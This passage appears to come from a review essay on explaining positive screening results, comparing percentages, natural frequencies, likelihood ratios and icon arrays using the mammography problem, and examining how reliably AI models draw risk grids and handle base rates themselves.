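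Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled 35 studies with 9,611 participants in a 2017 meta-analysis, reprinted in Jacobs's *On the Significance of Information* (2021). They estimated that, in the simplest kind of study, 4% of people solve the problem with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies.

| Participants | Correct with percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 60 students in Salzburg | 16% | 46% |
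| Physicians, colon cancer test | 1 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| 160 gynaecologists, before and after training | 21% | 87% |
| 440 business students and executives | 19.7% | 38.8% |
| 35 studies pooled, simplest design | 4% | 24% |

The pooled estimate is probably the best guide to how someone would do on their first such problem. The students in Salzburg had 30 tasks to practise on, and McDowell and Jacobs found that giving people several problems affected the results. Success rates in the studies they reviewed ranged from 0 to 90%. Adding a picture raised success by a further 22 or 23 percentage points in either format.

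Participants in these experiments had a harder task than an assistant's user would, because they had to work out the answer themselves. An assistant can do the calculation and tell the woman that 8 of the 103 women with positive results have cancer. She only has to follow the steps, which many people who can't find the answer unaided can presumably do. So more than 24% of users would probably understand. But the experiments don't show whether she would accept 8% as her own risk, since people solving a textbook problem have nothing at stake in the answer.

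### Why most people still fail

Three quarters of people still get the wrong answer when a problem gives them counts. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) investigates why, using the written calculations of 180 University of Regensburg students who were each given two problems, one in percentages and one in counts. In one problem, 10 of a town's 100,000 people are addicted to heroin. All 10 have fresh needle marks, and so do 190 of the people who aren't addicted, so 10 of the 200 people with needle marks are addicted.

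Across the two problems, 49% of the students given counts converted them to probabilities before calculating. Only 9% of those students got the answer right, compared with 61% of those who kept the counts. Of the students given percentages, only 18% converted them to counts. 53% of that group got the answer right, compared with 13% of those who kept the percentages.

Weber and colleagues attribute this to *Einstellung*, the tendency to keep using a familiar method when an easier one is available. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water with three jars. He taught people a roundabout method, and most of them kept using it when a simple one would have worked. Many then failed a puzzle that only the simple method could solve. German schools teach probability mainly through percentages and fractions, and Weber and colleagues suspect that some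 students don't think of counting as proper mathematics.

The students chose their own method, so weaker students may have been more likely to convert and might have failed anyway. This is less likely because the 42 students training to teach mathematics at academic secondary schools used counts about as rarely as the others did, yet got 50% of the answers right, compared with 21% for everyone else. The wording may have encouraged conversion, though, because the question asked for a "proportion", while most experiments with natural frequencies ask how many people out of how many.

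The woman with the mammogram gave her figure as a percentage, "80%". An assistant could explain that this means 8 of the 10 women with cancer, and then use only counts until it reaches the 8 out of 103. If it switches formats at every step, she has to do the conversions that many of the students in Regensburg failed at.

Some people who work with the counts still choose the wrong group. In the Salzburg experiment, students gave the test's sensitivity as their answer, or made an error very close to the inverse fallacy, in 67 of 433 attempts with standard percentages and 36 of 445 with the equivalent counts. Counts roughly halved the rate of these errors. Fenwick and colleagues suggest that many readers probably don't switch groups when they are told how many of the women *with cancer* test positive but the question is about the women *with a positive test*.

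In a questionnaire study of 342 college students, Chapman and Liu found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. Wording can also make a large difference, even without pictures. Fenwick and colleagues cite experiments by Ottley and others in which rewording the same problem raised the success rate from about 5% to over 40%. An assistant that writes counts into a dense sentence could easily lose much of their benefit.

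Fenwick and colleagues think the field has concentrated too much on which format works best and should ask how people become good at these problems. They argue that people have a repertoire of methods, some sound and some not, and that natural frequencies make one sound method easy for beginners to find. They support this with an analysis by Woike and others of more than 10,000 answers to problems stated in percentages. Six rules, including Bayes' rule and several mistaken ones, accounted for about 64% of the answers.

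Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had seen students use a few of the sound methods. One drew a beam to represent everyone in the problem and cut pieces off each end to compare them. Others used shortcuts. Dividing the base rate by the false-positive rate, for example, gives roughly the right answer when the condition is rare, the test detects most cases and false positives greatly outnumber true ones. For the mammogram problem, that gives 1 ÷ 9.6, or about 10%, which is close to the exact answer of 7.8%.

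The evidence that trained people can do well with percentages alone is still limited, and part of it is Fenwick and colleagues' own unpublished study. If they are right, a user with a background in statistics may prefer the formula. An assistant could still begin with counts, which would take such a user very little time.

### A second positive test

Doctors often follow a positive screening result with another test, and counts can show why a second positive result raises the woman's chance of cancer. If the second test has the same error rates as the mammogram and makes its errors independently, a positive result raises her chance to 41%.

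Starting with 100,000 women keeps the counts large enough to divide again. Of the 1,000 with cancer, 800 test positive on the first test, and 640 of those test positive again on the second. Of the 99,000 without cancer, 9,504 test positive on the first test, and about 912 of those test positive again. After one positive test, the chance of cancer is 800 out of 10,304, or 7.8%. After two, it is 640 out of 1,552, or 41%.

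The calculation is faster with the likelihood ratio, which rounds to 8. Multiplying the starting odds of 10 to 990 by 8 for each positive test gives 80 to 990 after one and 640 to 990 after two. The probability after two is 640 / (640 + 990), or 39%. This is slightly below 41% because the likelihood ratio was rounded down from 8.3.

*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) compared the two methods in a preregistered crossover trial. The researchers published their plan beforehand and gave every participant both formats. The 167 medical students and 162 psychology students saw the mammography figures presented as a test for an unnamed virus. They read counts in one format, and in the other they read the odds of infection and learned that a positive result multiplies those odds by eight.

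| Correct answers | Natural frequencies | Odds and likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|
| After one positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| After two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |

To add a second test using counts, participants had to turn "8 out of 10" back into 80%, apply it to the 8 infected people who had tested positive, and then do the same kind of calculation for the 95 uninfected people who had tested positive. Of the 119 who solved the problem for one test, only 12 also solved it for two. With odds, they only had to multiply by 8 again, and 29 of the 71 who solved the problem for one test also solved it for two. But nine in ten participants still failed on two tests with the better format, so few users could manage two tests alone with either format.

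Odds also have disadvantages that matter in a conversation. Many participants calculated the 80 correctly but got the other number wrong. On a scale from −50 (very hard to understand) to 50 (very easy), the typical rating was 19 for counts and −15 for odds. Participants also judged the same test to be more accurate when they read about it in odds. A woman who reads that her result makes cancer "eight times as likely" may remember the eight and forget how small her chance was to begin with.

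Earlier research had suggested that counts work well for several tests. Hoffrage and colleagues gave medical students more complicated problems, including some with two or three tests, and natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers by an average of 37 percentage points. In a second study, after a short lesson on counts for a single test, students solved 81% of problems with two tests. The results differ because the students had a different task. Schulz and colleagues point out that in earlier studies of this kind, researchers had already worked out how many people test positive on both tests, so participants only had to pick the right numbers.

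An assistant can also work out the group sizes. It can calculate with the likelihood ratio, which makes a mistake less likely, and then tell the woman that of 1,552 women with two positive results, 640 have cancer. Odds are more useful to a medical student, who will meet many combinations of tests and base rates and won't have anyone to count the groups for her.

### When percentages do as well

In 2011 Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz reported a large trial in which natural frequencies had no such advantage. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, they randomly assigned nearly 3,000 American adults to read tables that gave the benefits and side effects of drugs as percentages, as "x in 1,000", as frequencies with varying denominators, or as percentages combined with one of the two kinds of frequency. Participants answered an average of 13 or 14 of 18 questions correctly. Woloshin and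 Schwartz concluded that natural frequencies weren't the best format for this purpose. A review that year by the Cochrane Collaboration, which assesses medical evidence, had concluded that health professionals and consumers understood natural frequencies better than probabilities.

Gigerenzer (2011) replied in *What are natural frequencies?* that the two conclusions conflict only because they rest on different definitions of "natural frequency". By his definition, a natural frequency counts people for whom two things are true, such as having a disease and testing positive. A table showing that 20 in 1,000 people get a headache from a drug contains an ordinary frequency. Readers don't have to combine it with a base rate, so the format has no difficult calculation to simplify. His explanation is convincing, and Woloshin and Schwartz's advice still holds for the kind of information they tested.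 If a user just wants to know how common a side effect is, an assistant can tell her "2%".

Natural frequencies don't help with every question about two events. In *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024) asked participants for joint probabilities, such as the share of all women screened who both have cancer and test positive. They found no overall advantage for counts. When the information was in a table with two rows and two columns, participants did better with percentages, probably because one of the cells already contained the answer. They cite two earlier studies that used such tables. Participants in one got 96% right with percentages and 79% with counts, and participants in the other got 78% and 52%.

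Percentages are also easier to apply to a group of a different size. Ayal and Beyth-Marom found that when the data described a group of one size and the question concerned a group of another, people did better if the question asked for a probability. If the woman wants to know how many of the 40 women who got positive results at her clinic last month have cancer, she can work out the answer, about 3, more quickly from "about 8%" than from "8 out of 103". So an assistant has good reason to give both, using the counts to explain the result and the percentage to state it.

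### Whether the lesson lasts

A user who understands one explanation may still be unable to interpret her next test result. In 2001 Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer compared two kinds of training. Some participants learned to put probabilities into Bayes' rule, and others learned to turn them into grids or trees of natural frequencies. Hardly anyone could solve the problems beforehand. Fenwick and colleagues report that the success rate immediately after training was about 60% for those taught the rule and between 75% and 90% for those taught natural frequencies. Five weeks later it had fallen to about 20% for those taught the rule, while those taught natural frequencies still did well.

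Motivation explains some of that gap. When Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer offered a reward for good performance, participants who had learned the rule stayed at about 70%, and some said they had reviewed the material. Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage also found an advantage for natural frequencies at a medical school, without offering a reward. Two months after a one-hour class, 47% of the students who had learned to use natural frequencies solved a problem correctly, compared with 16% of those who had learned the formula.

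Other training studies suggest that a clear picture of the groups may matter more than using counts. Sirota and others taught students with diagrams, giving the numbers as either counts or probabilities. Between 64% and 74% of the students could solve the problems afterwards and about 55% still could a week later, with no sign of a difference between the two wordings. In a study of South Korean medical students by Kim and others, about 86% succeeded after training with either counts or formulas. Counts helped more than formulas for students new to the subject, while those who already knew the formula often did as well or better by continuing to use it.

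All of these people had a lesson and exercises, which is more than a user gets from a few sentences in a chat. The closest comparison is probably a tutorial by Talboy and Schneider that took less than ten minutes. About 70% of the people who completed it solved at least one problem in natural frequencies, compared with just under 55% of those who hadn't taken it. The gain was modest, and the tutorial was still several times longer than most people would want from an assistant.

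People may not learn much from their own results either. Hoffrage and colleagues note that humans and animals often judge probabilities well after seeing many cases one by one, but a patient sees only her own case. If her biopsy finds no cancer, she learns that her positive mammogram was a false alarm, but not how common false alarms are.

The woman deciding what to do about her follow-up appointment needs to remember the explanation only until the appointment. If she has another test next year, she can ask again, and the assistant can explain the result using 1,000 women again. Teaching her to do this herself would be more ambitious, and it would probably work least well for the people who need it most. Steib and others tested four computer-based courses on 515 law and medical students. Students improved on all four, but those who had been good at mathematics beforehand gained the most.

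## Icon arrays and other pictures of risk

In McDowell and Jacobs's meta-analysis, adding a picture to the counts roughly doubled the share of people who could solve a problem like the mammogram one. One such picture is an *icon array*, a grid of small figures, one for each person, coloured to show how many are affected. Patients may well have seen one in a decision aid, which helps them choose between treatments. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* found icon arrays in 92 of 198 decision aids and bar graphs in only 3.

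An icon array can show the mammography problem with 1,000 figures in 25 rows of 40. Dark figures are women with breast cancer, pale figures are women without it, and the background is yellow for a positive mammogram and white for a negative one. The top row begins with 2 dark figures on white, the women whose cancer the mammogram missed. The next 8 are dark on yellow, the women with cancer who test positive. The next 95 are pale on yellow, the false alarms, and they fill the rest of the top row, the second row and 25 places in the third. The other 895 are pale on white, the women without cancer who test negative.

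The woman's 80% and the correct 8% describe the same 8 figures. The 80% is their share of the 10 dark figures, and the 8% is their share of the 103 on yellow. The sentence "the test detects 80% of cancers" leaves out the 103, and readers can easily overlook a denominator even when a sentence includes one. The denominator is hard to miss on the grid because the false alarms take up about twelve times as much space as the true ones.

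The layout matters too. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (Cui, Lo and Liu, 2023) reviews experiments on pictures for problems like this one. In one experiment, people judged the risk better when the icons for ill people who tested positive were close to the icons for the others who tested positive.

### Trees, tables and bars

A tree diagram splits 1,000 women into 10 with cancer and 990 without, then splits each group by test result. Of the women with cancer, 8 test positive and 2 negative; of those without, 95 test positive and 895 negative. The diagram doesn't show the total of 103 positive tests, so the reader has to find the 8 and the 95 on separate branches and add them. A *double tree* continues downwards and joins those two branches into 103. Cui and colleagues describe a comparison in which people did better with double trees than with ordinary ones, though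 as of 2023 nobody had repeated it.

A two-by-two table also includes the total:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mammogram | 8 | 95 | 103 |
| Negative mammogram | 2 | 895 | 897 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Trees and tables help far more when they contain counts rather than percentages. In an experiment by Binder and others, people who had one of these diagrams solved 51% of problems stated in natural frequencies and 6% of those stated in percentages. Without a diagram, the figures were 26% and 2%. Medical students have done much better with percentages, solving 73% of problems when they had a double tree. But Fenwick and colleagues point out that the double trees already contained the relevant probabilities, so the students only had to find the right one.

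A bar chart shows risk as lengths instead of icons to count. Starns and others taught people to draw one bar for women with cancer and one for women without it, then shade the part of each bar that tests positive. The shaded lengths give the odds that a woman who tests positive has cancer, about 8 to 95. People's answers improved after the lesson. The method is awkward for rare conditions, though, because if the bar for women without cancer is 10 centimetres long, the bar for women with cancer is only 1 millimetre.

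Icon arrays may have an advantage because people can count the figures. Böcherer-Linder and Eichler compared icon arrays with *unit squares*, which show each group as part of a square's area, and people did much better with the icon arrays.

### Reading a number off a picture

Studies of risk pictures often don't distinguish between three outcomes. A viewer may read a number that the picture displays, such as 8 in 100, infer a positive predictive value that it doesn't state, or make a different decision because of it. A picture can help with one of these and not the others.

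Kandel, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Graphical Perception of Icon Arrays versus Bar Charts for Value Comparisons*, showed 341 people two values between 0 and 100, as icon arrays or as bars, and asked how far apart the values were. The charts disappeared after two seconds, too soon for people to count every icon. When people compared charts side by side and the true difference was between 20 and 80, their estimates were off by an average of 5.5 points with icons and 6.0 with bars. For smaller or larger differences, the average errors were 2.4 points with icons and 3.6 with bars.

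Icon arrays have only a tiny advantage over bars in the middle range. But the woman's chance of cancer rose from 1% to 8%, the kind of small difference that icons show best. Two grids of 100 figures, one with 1 dark figure and the other with 8, would probably show her the change better than two bars.

Participants who scored below average on a short test of number and graph skills made larger errors, and icons helped them about as much as they helped everyone else. But nobody in this experiment had to combine a base rate with a test result, the task in which people with weak number skills seem to benefit most from icon arrays.

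### Patients who struggle with numbers

*Visual aids improve diagnostic inferences and metacognitive judgment calibration* (Garcia-Retamero, Cokely and Hoffrage, 2015) reports a study of 108 patients at four hospitals in Jaén and Granada, Spain. None had medical training, their average age was 52, and 86% had no more than a high-school education. Each patient read about a mammogram, a stool test for colon cancer and a genetic test for diabetes, and estimated how many people with a positive result had the disease. All the patients received natural frequencies, and half also received a grid of squares showing everyone at risk, the people with the disease and the people who tested positive.

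Patients with the grid answered 55% of the questions correctly, and patients with only the numbers answered 32% correctly. The researchers also used twelve questions to measure *numeracy*, or skill with numbers, and divided the patients into a higher and a lower group. The grid helped the lower group a lot and the higher group only slightly. Among patients with the grid, numeracy no longer predicted who answered correctly. With about 27 patients in each combination of numeracy and format, the difference in benefit between the groups was barely statistically significant, so its true size is uncertain.

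In an earlier study by Garcia-Retamero and Hoffrage, grids improved the answers of both doctors and patients. Cui and colleagues describe an experiment in which most fourth-graders solved at least half of such problems with icon arrays, as did most children with dyscalculia, a learning disability that affects arithmetic.

The Spanish patients believed they had answered about 72% of the questions correctly, whether or not they had a grid. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues argue that the grid worked partly by making patients better judges of their own accuracy. They measured this by subtracting each patient's actual score from the score the patient expected, so, as they acknowledge, this measure overlaps with the measure of accuracy. A simpler reading is that the grid helped patients answer more questions correctly without changing their confidence. Either way, a user who has read only the counts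 may tell an assistant that she understands them when she doesn't.

### When a picture makes no difference

Some experiments have found no benefit from pictures. In one by Khan and others, only 20% of participants solved the mammography problem, and pictures did not significantly improve their accuracy. Most participants (89%) said they had used the pictures, but some found them confusing and relied on the text, and others doubted their credibility.

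Several of the null results in Cui and colleagues' review concern only whether realistic icons work better than abstract ones. Sirota and others found that they don't. In a later experiment, *Icon Arrays for Medical Risk Communication* (2024), 866 German adults saw a hypothetical ten-year risk of heart disease shown with either little people or smiley faces, in either black and white or red and yellow. According to the University of Bonn's *Icon Arrays für die medizinische Risikokommunikation*, neither the type of icon nor the colors affected how people perceived the risk or how well they remembered it. So an assistant can use plain circles, but these results are not evidence against using icon arrays.

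A picture may also add little if the words are already clear. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, a review, describes an experiment by Sloman and others in which nested circles didn't improve on counts. They suggested that a picture helps only when readers can't already tell which group is part of which. The review also lists experiments in which pictures did improve on counts, and calls the evidence conflicting.

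Cui and colleagues attribute the mixed results to differences in the problems and in the people solving them. Results depend on which number a problem starts with, as well as on whether it uses counts or percentages. In an experiment by Talboy and Schneider, people did best when a short, clearly laid-out problem began with how many people test positive rather than how many are ill. People with better numerical and spatial skills tend to do better, but it is less clear how spatial skill affects the use of pictures. In one study, people with poor spatial skills seemed to do worse with a picture than without one. Brase and Hill found that spatial skill predicted success with or without a picture.

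These explanations are plausible, but researchers have rarely varied the wording and the picture in the same experiment, so nobody knows how much each contributes. Talboy and Schneider's result is the easiest for an assistant to apply. The assistant can begin with the 103 women who test positive, because the user knows she is one of them.

### From understanding to decisions

Few researchers have tested whether icon arrays lead to better decisions. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues cite earlier work in which visual aids encouraged healthy behaviour, including condom use and screening for sexually transmitted diseases. That work was about preventing or detecting an illness, not what to do after a positive result. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues did not ask the Spanish patients what they would do next.

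A picture can also influence a choice without improving understanding. In a second experiment, Kandel and colleagues gave 164 people three seconds to view charts of cancer survival before and after treatment with two drugs, and asked which drug they would choose or recommend. When the drugs were equally effective, participants with better number and graph skills chose the one shown in a bar chart 55% of the time. When they chose the worse drug, it was the one in a bar chart 61% of the time. Kandel and colleagues suspect that a solid bar makes an effect look larger. An assistant comparing two treatments should therefore use the same type of chart for both.

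Interactive displays let people change the figures themselves. Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, asked 15 people to explore a sample patient's risk of type 2 diabetes as if it were their own. A bar chart compared the risk with the population average, and participants could change the patient's age, weight and smoking status to see the effect on the risk. The researchers compared nine participants' actual understanding with how much they thought they understood. Six had understood more than they thought, unlike the overconfident Spanish patients.

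The participants were the researchers' classmates, colleagues and relatives, mostly with a background in science or technology. The study also had no static version for comparison, so it can't show whether interaction helped. Cui and colleagues describe some earlier experiments in which interactive displays improved people's reasoning and one in which adding interaction sometimes made it worse.

Some people couldn't tell whether the percentage in the diabetes display meant that the patient had diabetes now or would develop it later, and one asked whether it covered ten years or a lifetime. People also trusted the display less when it contradicted their expectations, for example when losing weight appeared to raise the risk. A woman who expects 80% may likewise distrust a grid that shows 8%. The grid needs a caption identifying the percentage as her chance of having cancer now, and a sentence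 explaining why that chance is so low.

She should go to her follow-up appointment whether her chance is 8% or 80%, so a grid that completely corrected her belief shouldn't change that decision. Researchers who measured only attendance would wrongly conclude that the grid had failed. The grid might help her sleep better before the appointment or improve what she tells her employer, but no experiment described here measured effects like these.

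### Drawing the grid in a chat

An assistant can give the woman her 8% without a picture. Mandel and Navarrete (2015), in *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, describe a proposal that doctors should give patients this kind of figure wherever feasible, using the patient's own reference class, so that patients can focus on the decision instead of the arithmetic. *Bayesian versus diagnostic information in physician-patient communication* similarly advises doctors to tell patients what share of people with a positive result are ill. It recommends adding a picture when a doctor has only the base rate and the test's error rates. But giving the woman only the 8% leaves her 80% unexplained, and a grid can help explain it.

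A grid of 1,000 icons won't fit comfortably on a phone. In *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, a randomised online survey, participants preferred an array of 100 person icons to the other graphics and read it correctly most often. With only 100 women, though, the mammography numbers need rounding. One woman has cancer and tests positive, and about 10 healthy women also test positive, so 1 in 11 women who test positive, or 9%, has cancer. That is close enough to the unrounded 8%, but the array no longer shows the cancers that the mammogram misses.

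Another option is to draw only the 103 women who test positive. Each black circle is a woman with cancer, and each white circle is a woman without it:

```
●●●●● ●●●○○ ○○○○○ ○○○○○
○○○○○ ○○○○○ ○○○○○ ○○○○○
○○○○○ ○○○○○ ○○○○○ ○○○○○
○○○○○ ○○○○○ ○○○○○ ○○○○○
○○○○○ ○○○○○ ○○○○○ ○○○○○
○○○
```

This shows the woman her chance directly, and the groups of five make it easy to check. It doesn't show where the 80% comes from, so the assistant would have to add that 10 of the original 1,000 women had cancer and the mammogram found 8 of them.

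*Communicating cancer treatment with pictogram-based timeline visualizations* predicts that AI tools will make it easier to produce visual aids from written prompts. However, nobody seems to have published a test of icon arrays made by AI models, so we don't know how often they contain the right number of icons. The closest evidence comes from studies of how well models draw a given number of objects or copy repeated characters.

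Image generators often draw the wrong number of objects when asked for many. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on requests for 1 to 100 objects and scored the results from 0 to 1, where 1 means exactly the number requested. For prompts with one kind of object, the best commercial system scored below 0.75 on requests for up to 25, and none scored above 0.16 on requests for 76 to 100. The scores for crowded images are rough because both people and software had trouble counting the objects. Prompts for a grid produced more accurate counts than prompts for a scene or a random arrangement.

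Some of those images date from early 2025, and newer systems may do better. But *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026), from November, still describes image models as rarely exact beyond ten objects. In its own tests of five open models, two stopped following the requested number soon after ten, and two others followed it only loosely up to 25.

A language model that prints the grid as text may print the wrong number of symbols. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models copy random text almost perfectly but often write too much or too little when the text is one character repeated many times. A model normally finds its place by matching what it has just written to the original, but in a long run of identical characters every place looks the same. Given 300 copies of one letter, Qwen3.5 with its reasoning mode off sometimes wrote too many, sometimes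 too few and sometimes nothing.

The grid also shows the 895 healthy women who test negative as a long run of identical symbols, although printing a grid differs from copying one. Short, numbered rows would probably help the model track its position in the grid, but Guo and colleagues did not test that.

Some mistakes in the picture would matter more than others. If the model left out 100 of the 895, the woman's chance of cancer would still look like 8 in 103, but drawing 8 extra dark figures on yellow would make it look like 16 in 111, or 14%, and the picture would contradict the text beside it.

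An assistant that can run code can do better by writing a short program that repeats each symbol the required number of times and checks the totals before displaying the grid. The count would then be right as long as the assistant supplied the right numbers. An assistant that can't run code can use the two-by-two table instead, which needs only nine numbers and has no symbols to count.

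## Whether language models neglect base rates themselves

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people regularly mistake a test's sensitivity for their own risk, so a model could have learned to make the same mistake. It would then put the woman's chance of cancer at 80% even if she had never suggested that figure. The third premise of the argument for correction is that the model gets the point right itself and says it clearly, but clear wording, counts and pictures won't help if the model's own probabilities are wrong.

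Researchers have several ways of testing those probabilities:

- The problem supplies every number, as the mammography problem does, and the model has to combine them.
- The problem leaves out the base rate, and the model has to supply one.
- The model reads about a patient and estimates the chance of disease before and after a test result.
- The model states a base rate, the likelihood of the evidence and a final probability, and the researcher checks whether they fit together.

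A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Most of the evidence comes from problems that supply every number needed, but the woman with the mammogram gave only the test's sensitivity.

### A measure of neglect

The odds form of Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of illness before the test by the likelihood ratio. Raising the earlier odds to a power, b, lets the base rate count for more or less than it should:

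odds after the test = (odds before the test)^b × likelihood ratio

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

logit(posterior) = b × logit(prior) + log(likelihood ratio)

The *logit* of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds. The *prior* is the base rate, and the *posterior* is the probability after the test. Bayes' rule corresponds to b = 1. The base rate has no influence when b = 0 and too little when b is between 0 and 1.

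In the textbook mammogram problem, logit(1%) is −4.60 and the log of the likelihood ratio is 2.12. An answer of 80% has a logit of 1.39, so b is (1.39 − 2.12) ÷ −4.60, or about 0.16.

| Answer to the mammography problem | b |
|---|---|
| 1% (test ignored) | 1.46 |
| 7.8% (correct) | 1 |
| 46% | 0.5 |
| 80% (inverse fallacy) | 0.16 |
| 89% (base rate ignored) | 0 |

The top row shows a weakness of the measure. Someone who sticks to 1% after a positive result has ignored the test, but the formula counts every error as an error about the base rate, so b is above 1.

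A single answer can also hide neglect. Someone who commits the inverse fallacy answers 80% whatever the base rate is. Her b is 0.16 when the base rate is 1%, 0.33 when it is 10% and 0.87 when it is 30%, although she ignored it every time. A safer method is to vary the base rate, keep the test the same and measure how much the answers change. If the answers are plotted against the base rates, both as logits, correct answers form a line with a slope of 1, while hers have a slope of 0. The height of the line also matters, because a model could respond correctly to changes in the base rate and still misjudge how strong the test's evidence is.

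### Early results

In 2023 Adam Rodman and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, five cases that 553 clinicians had already judged. The cases involved common tests, including mammography, and GPT-4 had to estimate the chance of disease before and after the result. After a negative result, its estimates were more accurate than the clinicians' in all five cases. After a positive result, they were more accurate in two cases, about as accurate in two and less accurate in one. GPT-4's advantage was smaller for positive results like the woman's, and clinicians are not a demanding standard for this task.

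Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier tested GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro for ten cognitive biases in 2024, using pairs of clinical cases. They found most of the biases, often in a stronger form than in doctors. For example, 75% of answers recommended surgery for lung cancer when the statistics described survival, compared with 12% when the same statistics described deaths. Base-rate neglect was the exception. In a case about a positive screening test for a virus, 94% of answers to one version and 93% to the other corrected for false positives.

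Not all models of that period did so well. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put sixteen classic questions to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024. One question tested base-rate neglect, using an experiment from the 1973 paper with the engineers and lawyers. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave the rational answer every time. Claude 3 Opus never gave it, but only 10% of its answers matched the usual human error, and the rest were wrong in some other way.

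A wrong answer to a base-rate problem doesn't by itself show that a model neglects base rates as people do. The model may have made an arithmetic error or misread the question, and explaining why base rates matter would not fix either problem. Bini and colleagues used only one question on base-rate neglect, so they couldn't measure how a model's answers respond to different base rates.

### Problems that supply every number

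Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, measured the slope directly in much newer models. He wrote 24 scenarios that avoided the wording of the classic problems and gave each a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30%. One version of the test had a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, which makes the correct answers 8%, 50% and 79%. The other had a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, which makes them 14%, 64% and 87%. Each prompt stated that the person was chosen at random from those who tested positive and that nothing else was known about them, which removes the reference class problem.

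The models included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. Their slopes were close to 1 and their errors were small. Jhang planned to test formally whether the slopes fell below 1, but he dropped the test for every model because the answers in his pilot were almost perfect.

Current models easily solve textbook base-rate problems. In the pooled human studies, about 4% of people solved a similar problem when the information was given as percentages. Jhang's scenarios were new, so memorised answers can't explain the difference.

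The results were worse when Jhang put the numbers into short stories and, for most models, switched off the extended reasoning they can do before answering. Each model read eight stories and answered in four formats. The table gives the average error for percentage answers.

| Model | Reasoning | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | On | 0.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Off | 6.4 |
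| GPT-4o mini | Off | 19.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 120B | Off | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 32.9 |

Qwen3-8B had done well on the plainly laid-out problems with reasoning off too, though Jhang ran it through a different service for the stories. Of its 32 answers to the stories, 14 matched one of the three percentages in the story. This looks like the inverse fallacy, but Jhang counted a match with any of the three, including the base rate, so some of the 14 may be a different mistake.

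Calculating before answering seems to account for much of the difference. In a later set of problems, four models' average error fell from 5.1 points to 0.8 when the prompt asked them to work through the arithmetic, but rose to 10.5 when it asked for several guesses with a weight for each. A template with separate lines for the starting estimate, the effect of the evidence and the answer, which a model can fill in without doing the arithmetic, had mixed results in the stories. Across all the answer scales Jhang tried, it cut Nemotron's error from 24 points to 17 but raised GPT-4o mini's from 16 to 25.

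A worried user's prose question about an appointment doesn't look like a request for a calculation. These results give developers good reason to have an assistant calculate before it states a risk, even when the arithmetic seems trivial.

### What bias batteries measure

A bias battery tests a model for many cognitive biases at once, often combining the results into one score. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts biases into four families. The judgment family has a category called "Base-rate & Probabilistic Reasoning", which includes both the engineers and lawyers problem and the Linda problem.

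The Linda problem tests a different error from base-rate neglect, called the *conjunction fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the feminist bank teller, which can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky explained both errors by saying that people judge probability by resemblance, which is a reason to put the two in one category. But you can solve the Linda problem without knowing how common bank tellers or feminists are.

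A model can do well on base-rate questions and less well on conjunction questions, or the reverse. Claude 3 Opus never gave the rational answer to Bini and colleagues' base-rate question but answered their conjunction question correctly every time. Jhang found a slight tendency toward the conjunction fallacy in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which were all nearly perfect on base rates. He asked the models for the probability of a conjunction and of its less likely part. When he asked for the two in separate conversations rather than together, the difference between them shifted 2 to 3 points toward the fallacy.

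Huang and colleagues' score for judgment covers thirty kinds of bias, including base-rate neglect, with 100 pairs of prompts for each. In a typical pair, a marketing manager estimates the chance that a new line of eco-friendly cleaning products will succeed, and one version adds that a competitor has just succeeded with a similar line. The score is how far the added sentence moves the estimate. Averaged over all thirty biases, the additions lowered estimates by 4.3 points for GPT-4o mini, 7.7 for Llama 3.3 70B and 2.7 for Qwen2.5 72B.

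These numbers can't show whether the three models neglect base rates. The combined score could be high because of sunk costs, or low because upward and downward shifts cancelled out. A competitor's success is also some evidence that the product will sell, so a careful manager might raise her estimate a little. In the mammography problem, a positive result should raise the estimated probability of cancer substantially, from 1% to 7.8%. That correct shift would count as an error if the score treated any shift as bias.

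The same difficulty affects another result from Huang and colleagues. Telling the models to think carefully and rely only on objective facts lowered their accuracy on judgment problems by 4.4 points. But Huang and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if it matched the one the model had given without the added sentence, so the lower score may mean that the instruction made the models pay more attention to relevant evidence. They also list the five judgment biases that responded best to this instruction and the five that responded worst, and base-rate neglect is on neither list.

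### Whether a model's probabilities fit together

Researchers rarely have a correct answer to compare a model's estimates with in real cases, but they can check whether the model's figures are consistent with each other. If they aren't, at least one must be wrong. Consistent figures can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that wrongly put the base rate of breast cancer at 32% could put the woman's chance of having it at 80% without contradicting itself.

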